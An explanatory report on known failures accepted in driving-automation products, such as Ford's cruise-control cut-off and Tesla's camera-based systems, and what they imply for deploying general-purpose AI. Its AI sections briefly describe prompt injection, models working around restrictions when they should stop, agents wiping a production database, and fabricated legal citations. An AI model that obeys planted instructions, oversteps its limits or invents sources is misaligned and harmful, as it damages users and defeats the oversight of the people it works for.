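# Known failures accepted in driving automation, and what they warn about deploying general-purpose AI

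## What is an accepted failure, and who is supposed to catch it?

Driving automation is hardware and software that controls a car's steering, speed or both for long stretches of a trip. A general-purpose AI is a model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify. Companies in both fields sell products with weaknesses they know about and rely on a person, usually the customer, to step in before a weakness causes harm.

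The adaptive cruise control on Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E holds a set speed and slows down behind slower traffic, but above 65 mph it does not slow for a stationary vehicle, even one that the sensors have detected. Ford chose this behaviour because the sensors sometimes mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car at long range, and it did not want its cars braking unnecessarily in fast traffic. The owner's manual carried general warnings about the cruise control but did not mention the 65 mph limit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described this in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two crashes that killed three people.

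The equivalent failure for a chatbot is citing a court case that never existed. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland attorney whose violations included citing four cases invented by an AI tool and being dishonest about them, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A false statement, source or quotation that a model presents as true is a fabrication, which many people call a "hallucination". In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Simon Willison (2025) noted that two years had already passed since the first widely publicised incident, and that he had hoped the story would put other lawyers on their guard. Developers also know about the problem, but an opinion article in National Magazine complained that their response has been a small line at the bottom of the screen that reads "AI can make mistakes."

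### Accepted failures, unknown defects and approved risks

An accepted failure mode is a way of failing that the maker knows about and leaves in a product on sale, relying on something outside the system to prevent harm. That safeguard is mainly the driver for Ford's cruise control, and for the invented case it is the lawyer, then the opposing side and the judge.

An unknown defect is different because nobody can plan for it. In March 2023 a driverless car from the robotaxi company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected laser readings that gave the correct position. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote that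 many experts had thought such a crash nearly impossible for a car with those sensors. A defect like this becomes an accepted failure mode if the maker learns of it and keeps selling the product unchanged.

A maker can also know about a weakness, measure the remaining danger and formally approve it. Carmakers have a procedure for this in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. Its central idea is the triggering condition, a circumstance that sets off a known weakness. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. The flaw has no effect on a straight road, but when a slower vehicle is ahead in the lane on a curve, the car brakes too late and hits it.

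Under the ISO standard, a maker identifies the hazards, sets acceptance criteria for the risk that will remain, looks for triggering conditions, and modifies or restricts the function where needed. Tests must then show that the remaining risk meets the criteria, both in scenarios the maker knows about and in ones it has not thought of. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could have predicted and can be expected to design for. It does not cover deliberate abuse. The work continues after release, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes field monitoring that includes checking whether the estimate made at release was accurate. Separately, NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving driving automation.

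A simple product shows what a maker would have to measure, leaving the severity of the harm aside:

harm per mile = (triggering conditions met per mile) × (share the system fails to handle) × (share the person fails to catch)

When Ford's cruise control is running above 65 mph and the trigger is a stationary vehicle, the middle term is 1 by design. The car has a separate automatic emergency brake, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of that kind to respond with enough confidence at high speed and at night. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the last term. Ford said it was balancing missed vehicles against false braking, which is a sensible reason. But to measure the risk and judge it, a company would need figures for all three terms and a limit set beforehand.

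The terms also affect one another. People check a machine less as it proves reliable, which researchers call automation complacency, so halving the second term may raise the third.

### The driver's job at Level 2

Industry and regulators use the six levels of driving automation defined in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial driving automation, it handles both, while the human driver watches the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task while it is on. A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over, but a Level 4 system does not need one to within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system would not be limited to set conditions. Ford's BlueCruise, which combines cruise control with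 lane centring, is Level 2 even when the driver's hands are off the wheel. For drivers using Level 2 systems, a chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) says, "You must constantly supervise these support features".

The levels describe the role that the design gives the driver, whatever the driver does. According to the ISO/SAE text, a driver who stops watching the road still has that role "even while s/he is neglecting it". This is a reasonable way to sort products, but it means that a product stays at Level 2 no matter how much evidence there is that drivers neglect the role.

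*Unsafe At Any Level*, an article in Communications of the ACM by researchers on human-automation interaction, criticizes the job given to the Level 2 driver. The driver must do whatever part of driving the system does not do, supervise the system, decide when its use is appropriate, and take over immediately when necessary. The article calls this "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate what they can and assume that a human can do the rest. It compares the driver to a member of a two-person team who never saw the instructions, must take over without warning and finish the work if the other member fails, and takes all the blame.

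Carmakers build in some help for the driver. A driver monitoring system judges whether the driver is paying attention, usually with a camera or a steering-wheel torque sensor. Each feature also has an operational design domain, which *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where the feature is specifically designed to function. Hands-free BlueCruise, for example, works only on certain mapped highways and at speeds up to 80 mph. The cruise control's blind spot for stationary vehicles starts at 65 mph, so a driver can stay within the permitted domain and still encounter the accepted failure.

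### How a general-purpose model reaches its users

A car usually goes from its maker to a driver, but a general-purpose model often passes through another company before it reaches the user. The developer trains the model and may offer it directly, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It may also sell access to businesses, which build the model into their own products, such as a legal research tool or a customer-service assistant. The end user may not know whose model the product uses. The developer knows most about the model's general weaknesses, the business chooses the task, and the user sees the particular answer. Some developers also publish the model itself for anyone to run, and then have little control over how people use it.

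Developers set rules on what users may do with a model in a usage policy, which is usually part of the terms of service. Like an operational design domain, the policy limits where a system should be used, but it doesn't itself block other uses the way BlueCruise refuses to start hands-free mode on an unapproved road. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and they close some accounts, but a model that can draft a letter can generally draft a court filing too.

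More and more of these products are agents, AI models that take actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. An agent may show its user a permission prompt, a request for approval before it acts. The user then has a job much like the Level 2 driver's. For example, the user may have to catch prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text planted in a web page, email or file for instructions.

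### Three justifications

Makers defend accepted failures on three grounds: a person supervises, the maker gave a warning, and the product is safe on average.

People ordinarily supervise the imperfect tools they use. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* quotes Ford's position that its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle." The best argument for supervision is that it combines the machine's ability to keep to its lane without getting tired with the driver's ability to understand why the car ahead has just swerved. The argument can be stronger for AI, because checking an answer often takes much less effort than producing it. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes, has time to do it, and had a professional duty to do it before chatbots existed.

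The argument from warnings rests on consent. After Walter Huang died in a Tesla running Autopilot in 2018, the company argued that liability presupposes "a broken promise" and that there had been none, since Huang was "well aware that the Autopilot was not perfect", according to the Communications of the ACM article. This argument has particular force for general-purpose AI, because only the user can know whether an answer will end up in a pub quiz or a murder appeal. A clear warning, with a usage policy that forbids the riskiest uses, leaves the decision to the person who knows the stakes. But by the argument's own logic, users must know what a weakness is before they can consent to it, so they have not consented to the 65 mph limit if the manual leaves it out.

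The best case for releasing an imperfect product, even one whose failures do harm, starts with the harm it prevents on average. If drivers with a system crash less than drivers without it, holding it back until it is perfect means more deaths, even though nobody can name the people who would have lived. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) criticizes how people assign blame for automation, but accepts that automation has made air travel much safer overall. Removing a known weakness can also create another. A car that brakes for every possible obstacle will brake for bridges, and the driver behind may not stop in time. Some failures come to light only once a product is widely used. A language model that sometimes invents a source may still be very useful for translation or code, and one that refused whenever it might be wrong would be little help to anyone.

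Accepting a known failure requires a sound average. An aggregate safety statistic is a single figure, such as crashes per million miles or the share of bad answers, taken over all conditions of use. It can look good while one triggering condition remains deadly. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla said that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those without assistance "when used properly by an attentive driver", so its average depended on the driver's supervision.

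### How a flaw becomes normal, and who takes the blame

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 with a fault it knew about. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the records showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision process. Engineers would examine the damage after a flight, make a fix and see the shuttle return safely. The damage they had accepted then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a known departure from safe practice as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong.

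NASA's formal approval process, the Flight Readiness Review, did not stop this pattern. The review was adversarial and open to all, but senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their engineering analysis. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, concluded that the review had "ratified" the pattern, and that the pattern recurred with the foam debris that destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003. So an approved residual risk deserves more trust than an unmeasured one only if someone outside the project team can test the estimate.

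The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI companies in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that developers let agents act on model output that security practice would treat as untrusted, and that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shared the worry and wondered whether anyone would care before a prompt injection caused headline-grabbing economic harm. Rehberger argues from examples, without the kind of archive Vaughan had. Vaughan's idea fits prompt injection better than fabrication, because companies had an established practice to drift away from. It fits Ford's 65 mph limit less well, because the limit was a design choice and the NTSB does not describe a gradual slide.

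Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an accident involving a system they barely controlled. They absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact, but they protect the technology rather than the people using it. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later NTSB investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that Uber's self-driving mode switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. The safety driver, who may have been looking at a phone, still faced a possible manslaughter charge when Elish wrote.

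Elish did not think this happens after every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer, partly because months of inquiry came before the publicity and the operators could not see the malfunction. Her article covers public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. The Ohio attorney is a poor fit for the concept because the four cases were easy to check and the attorney then misled the court about them. A Mach-E driver is a closer fit, because the driver had a working brake pedal but the manual did not say that the cruise control would ignore a stopped car.

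### Who has compared cars with AI

Cummings made the best-known comparison in the 2023 essay, after working as senior safety adviser at NHTSA. She drew five lessons from self-driving cars: automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer; AI fails in ways that are hard to predict; statistical guesses are no substitute for judgment under uncertainty; models need maintenance as the world changes; and one machine's failure can disrupt a whole system, as when stalled robotaxis block fire engines. In her slides *Deploying AI*, she extended the lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker".

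Cummings's essay is now partly out of date. She wrote that a language model might produce nonsense while a car could kill, but AI agents have weakened that contrast. Rehberger lists cases of agents formatting hard drives and wiping a production database. Cummings also claimed that language models cannot tell whether their own estimates are good enough, but she was writing about the models of 2023, and today's are far more capable. Her second lesson concerns surprises, whereas an accepted failure is one the maker has already seen. Her warning that car companies tend to excuse their technology's bad behaviour and blame its users is more relevant here.

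Others use the same comparison to ask more of the user. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) argues that AI, like a car, is dangerous without a skilled driver, and that "Don't blindly trust AI" should become a rule like the one against drinking and driving. But its examples of what made cars acceptable include crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags, which protect people after the driver has already made a mistake.

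## Which perception failures recurred in driver-assistance crashes after they were known?

Two perception failures recur in US investigations of Level 2 systems. Cars fail to brake for vehicles that are stopped or crossing their path, and camera-based systems keep driving through sun glare, fog or dust without warning the driver in time. Investigators have a longer record of the braking failures, beginning with the first death they investigated.

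### Crossing trucks and a parked fire engine

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, hit the side of a truck trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The NTSB counts this as the first fatal crash of a car driving under partial automation. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, added that the radar ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, to keep the car from braking for signs. Ford later gave much the same reason for its 65 mph limit.

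NHTSA reconstructed the crash and found that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, Electrek reported. The agency concluded that Autopilot needs the driver's "continual and full attention". It also accepted that Tesla had told customers about the system's limits, although the information was "perhaps not as specific as it could be". It closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. By then Tesla had changed the software to rely more on radar, which could trigger braking without confirmation from the camera.

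In January 2018 a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine that was stopped in a carpool lane in Culver City, California, at the scene of an earlier crash. The vehicle ahead of the Tesla hid the fire engine until late and then changed lanes, a situation that test engineers call a "cut-out". With nothing left to follow, the Tesla sped up towards the speed its driver had set. Nobody was hurt in the collision, which happened at about 31 mph, too slow for high speed to explain the failure.

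In March 2019, nearly three years after the Williston crash, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove at about 69 mph under a trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car's driver died. Tesla told NTSB investigators that it had not designed the car's collision warning and automatic braking to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. By then this was an accepted weakness, and drivers could still switch Autopilot on where side roads crossed a highway.

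### Why stopped and crossing vehicles are hard to detect at speed

A car's radar measures how fast an object is approaching by the change in frequency of the reflected wave. Traffic moving in the same direction as the car stands out because it approaches more slowly than the scenery. A stopped vehicle is hard to distinguish from road signs, guardrails and bridges because they all approach at the car's own speed. A truck crossing at a right angle is also hard to distinguish from fixed objects, because it has almost no speed along the car's line of travel.

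A car that braked for every such reflection would brake constantly, so carmakers discount them. According to the NTSB, manufacturers may delay or rule out automatic emergency braking for a stationary vehicle that only the radar has detected. The Mach-E's emergency brake needs high confidence from radar and camera together. Its cruise control defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never registered as moving, which includes a car that was already stopped when it came into range but excludes one that slowed to a stop in view of the sensors.

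The camera then has to recognise the object, and the faster the car is going, the sooner it has to do so. The NTSB worked out how far ahead a car must start braking if it brakes at 1 g, about the hardest that a vehicle like the Mach-E can manage on a dry road, and needs 0.2 seconds to build up full force. The sum is:

stopping distance = 0.2*v* + *v*² / 2*g*

where *v* is the speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 62 mph the answer is 146 feet. The same formula gives about 28 feet at 25 mph and about 189 feet at 71 mph. So at highway speed the system has to be sure of what it has detected from nearly seven times as far away as at 25 mph. Ford told the NTSB that the chance of picking out the wrong object also rises with distance.

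False alarms are a serious problem because stopped cars are rare. If a car passed 10,000 signs and bridges for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and mistook one in a thousand of those signs and bridges for an obstacle, it would brake needlessly ten times for every real hazard. After a few false alarms, a driver may switch the system off.

A system that is unsure could sound a warning or ease off the accelerator instead of braking fully or not responding. The maker could also lower the system's maximum operating speed. Even late braking can greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. In the NTSB's example, a car traveling at 74 mph that starts braking hard 146 feet from a stationary vehicle still hits it, but at about 39 mph. Based on figures from a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, the slower impact reduces the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.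 Ford's cruise control does not provide that benefit above 65 mph.

Safety ratings did not reveal the weakness because none covered how the car responds to a stopped vehicle at 70 mph. When Ford built the two Mach-Es that crashed in 2024, the US government's rating programme tested automatic braking against a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and collision warnings at up to 45 mph. The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also tested braking only up to 25 mph. The European programme, Euro NCAP, went up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three. Euro NCAP has since added cut-out tests, but these end at 56 mph and the vehicle that comes into view is moving.

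### 956 Autopilot crashes

Teslas kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, as in Culver City, and these crashes led NHTSA to open an investigation of Autopilot in 2021. By the time it closed the investigation, EA22-002, the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It studied 446 in detail, using video, data logs and event recorders. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's accounts, with video and logs for some. The table gives the results from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

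| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
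| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the evidence was too thin, another driver was to blame, Autopilot was off or the crash had nothing to do with the investigation. People often misquote the total as the number of crashes Autopilot caused. The relevant group here is the 211 frontal crashes, which killed 14 people and injured 49.

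Even that figure is only a rough measure of the failure seen at Williston and Culver City, because NHTSA counted stationary and crossing vehicles together with other things in the car's path. One of its examples is a Model Y that hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. The figures are also counts, not rates, so they don't measure how often Autopilot misses an obstacle.

NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible before impact in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA checked how drivers responded, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The sample excludes drivers who noticed a stopped truck and braked in time, so it can't be used to estimate what share of drivers would fail to react.

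One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the one in Williston, Florida, seven years earlier. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. Between the two crashes, Tesla had given radar a larger role and then removed it from new cars. Autopilot still worked on highways with cross traffic.

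### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

The two Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated happened eight days apart. Both happened at night with the car in hands-free BlueCruise, and each time the vehicle ahead swerved out of the way just before the impact. Neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane, probably with its tail lights on and its hazard lights flashing. A Chevrolet ahead of the Ford changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, but the Ford drove straight into the Honda. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB found that alcohol had impaired that driver, which may be why the car had stopped there, and that the Ford's driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system.

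On 3 March, shortly after 3 a.m., another Ford Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them and crashed into the barriers further on. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

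This second Ford stored more data, so the NTSB could reconstruct what its sensors detected. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 209 feet from the Elantra, but it was almost certainly tracking the Genesis, which was 233 feet ahead and already 15 feet to the right. It recorded the Genesis again at 1.8 seconds. The next vehicle it recorded was the Elantra, 0.4 seconds before impact and 49 feet away. By the NTSB's braking formula, the Ford needed about 189 feet to stop, so it would have had to start braking at about the time it last tracked the Genesis.

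The camera never identified a threat. The NTSB thinks the late detection probably came from the radar alone, and confidence in it was too low for the system to request emergency braking. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash. Nobody knows whether the warning reached the driver, but it came too late for the driver to react.

In Philadelphia, the emergency brake did not respond because the system's detection was too uncertain, and better sensors might have changed that. The cruise control would not have slowed for the Elantra however good the detection was, because the car using it was traveling above 65 mph.

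The driver's behavior complicates the crash as evidence against the sensors, though. The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and she was probably using her phone. She was also driving 27 mph over the limit. At 71 mph, she had about five seconds to see the Elantra, compared with nearly eight at 45 mph. But BlueCruise made some of this possible, because the work zone's lower speed limit did not restrict the hands-free mode and Ford's speed-limit assistance was optional.

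In both cases the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it listed the driver's speed and the way Ford had combined speed assistance with BlueCruise as contributing factors.

Drivers could turn off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, so the NTSB asked Ford to prevent this in new cars and to limit speeding more tightly. The NTSB did not ask Ford to end the 65 mph cut-off in any of its six new recommendations. It came closest by asking the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for carmakers on known limitations, including maximum speeds that match what a system can do. A federal braking standard due in 2029 will also cover cars approaching stationary vehicles at highway speed.

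### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's decision to drop radar made a different weakness more prominent. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also stopped using the radar already installed in older cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

Musk defended the choice in messages published by Electrek's editor and quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar now added more noise than information, so the car would be safer without it. This argument has some merit, because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when two disagree, and a radar that keeps reporting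 bridges as obstacles can make that decision worse.

Radar works in fog, dust and low sun, so it tends to fail at different times from a camera. Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

Tesla responded to poor visibility with a degradation detection system, software that alerts the driver when the camera image becomes too poor. It sent the software as an update to both existing and new cars. The software must first detect that the cameras are failing, and the driver must then take over. If the software misses the failure, the driver gets no warning and has no particular reason to think anything is wrong.

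In October 2024 (PE24031), NHTSA began investigating perception failures in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), now sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). FSD can steer, brake and follow a route on city streets, but the driver must still supervise it. The agency started from four crashes. In one, in November 2023, a Model Y killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, according to The Verge's *Nhtsa tesla full self driving investigation crashes* (2024).

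By March 2026 the number of crashes had risen from four to nine, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed this first stage of the investigation, reports that the system failed to detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

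The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The timing suggests that the report and the update were connected, but NHTSA does not claim that one caused the other, and Tesla may have known about the problem earlier.

Tesla then concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weak result for a fix, because "may have affected" could mean an earlier warning that still came too late, and Tesla did not expect even that in the other six crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

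The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. In the opening document, NHTSA put the number of cars at about 3.2 million and stated its concern about both the original system and the updated one. It also listed six more recent incidents to examine. Tesla had told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying every crash with FSD in use, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count of nine crashes is therefore a minimum. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles these cars drive in glare or fog, which nobody has published.

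Radar is good at following a moving vehicle ahead, so it might have helped where FSD lost track of one. The case for radar is weaker in the Arizona crash, because a pedestrian reflects radar much less strongly than a car does. The Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia crashed despite having five radar units each.

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a different remedy, a new way of processing the camera signal called "direct photon-counting", eliminated the degradation caused by glare. Even if that is right, it would not obviously help with fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

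### What NHTSA wants to know about radar

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over during the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA wrote that the document "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency asked for related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments.

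Electrek argued that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis showing that radar detects things that cameras miss. If so, Tesla would have known about the gap, and about a way to close it, while it sold cars without radar. But the document is not public, and its title is not enough to confirm this. The title could refer to a handful of incidents or to one engineer's side of an argument. NHTSA's description is better evidence because the agency has the document, but it doesn't show when Tesla wrote the document or whether the analysis was sound.

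In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But a yellow alert with no chime is also easier to miss, and drivers depend on it to find out that the cameras are failing.

NHTSA also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards. Tesla's answer would show whether it measured both false braking and missed hazards before changing the balance between them.

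The agency also asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements was accurate. One was Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post saying the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's general defence is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene, according to Newsday's coverage of a separate FSD investigation.

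### When a known limit becomes a defect

US law does not require a car to detect every obstacle. A carmaker must recall a car if a defect poses an unreasonable safety risk, and a known limitation may not meet that test even if it has caused a death. NHTSA's two decisions on Autopilot show how it has applied the test. In 2017 it did not find a defect, although it knew that Autopilot had missed a crossing truck. In 2024 it said that the frontal crashes had "appropriately resulted in a safety defect finding", because attentive drivers would have avoided them.

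Autopilot could still miss a crossing truck in 2023, but the evidence about drivers had changed. NHTSA found that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system they could use almost anywhere. It also found that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes" (quoted by InsideEVs). In its December 2023 recall, Tesla accordingly addressed how Autopilot keeps drivers engaged, but did not promise that the car would recognise crossing trucks.

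Ford chose the 65 mph cut-off and explained it to investigators, so no one disputes that the company knew about it. The NTSB can criticise that choice but has no power to declare it a defect or order a recall.

The evidence on Tesla's cameras is less complete. Tesla knew in 2021 that poor visibility could impair them, because it built the degradation detection system that year. That does not show it knew then that the detector would miss ordinary glare or fog. By June 2024 the company had reported a death to NHTSA and was changing the software. Whether Tesla knowingly left the detector inadequate depends on what its engineers found between 2021 and June 2024, and on how quickly the update reached the cars.

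Those are among the things NHTSA has asked for. It also asked whether Tesla intends to recall cars over each change it has made and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA ends an engineering analysis by either closing the case or pressing for a recall. By early December 2026, it appeared to have done neither, and no reply from Tesla was public.

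## Which known weaknesses do general-purpose AI models ship with?

AI developers have volunteered much more about the weaknesses of their models than Tesla has about its cameras, which NHTSA had to ask about in writing. OpenAI and Anthropic have between them acknowledged that models state false things as fact, follow instructions planted by outsiders, follow their safety training less reliably in long conversations, and sometimes work around a restriction when they should stop. Both companies kept selling their models while working on these problems, so all four are accepted failure modes.

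### Fabrication

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why this produces some kinds of error and not others. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so models stop getting them wrong as they grow. But a model can't infer a particular person's birthday from a pattern. If the training text gives the date once or not at all, the model has no way to work it out, but it can still produce a plausible date because it has learned what birthdays look like. Court citations also have a fixed format, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year, so a model that knows no relevant case can still write a convincing citation.

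Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know. This has only partly worked, according to OpenAI, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while one that says "I don't know" has none. Developers compete on these tests, so they end up building models that guess.

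A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *k* points, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. It can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from answering and zero from abstaining, so answering pays only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right. If the penalty is one point, it should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and if the penalty is three points, only if it is at least 75% sure.

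OpenAI published results for two of its smaller 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column of the table shows those results with a one-point penalty applied.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older model is slightly better by the usual score, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. These are hard questions and old models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's products fabricate in everyday use. They do suggest that the rate is partly the developer's choice. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. But a chatbot that declined to answer half of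 its users' questions would annoy them, so developers weigh wrong answers against unhelpful ones, as Ford weighed missed vehicles against false braking.

OpenAI has acknowledged that "ChatGPT also hallucinates." It said that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, but that hallucination remained a fundamental challenge for all large language models.

Besides changing what they reward, developers let models look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the results. This makes an invented case less likely, but the model can still misstate what a real case decided, so the user still has to open the source and read it. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates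 of 17% to 33%. Those tools were from 2024, so current ones probably hallucinate less often.

Many users don't. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI fabrications. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These 1,390 cases all came after OpenAI's explanation of September 2025.

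The decline is probably real, and Charlotin credits it largely to better models and tools. At the current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, though he may still find more decisions from the weeks so far. He also thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". But the count has no denominator, so it doesn't give a failure rate. The database is mostly limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, in which case better supervision explains part of the decline.

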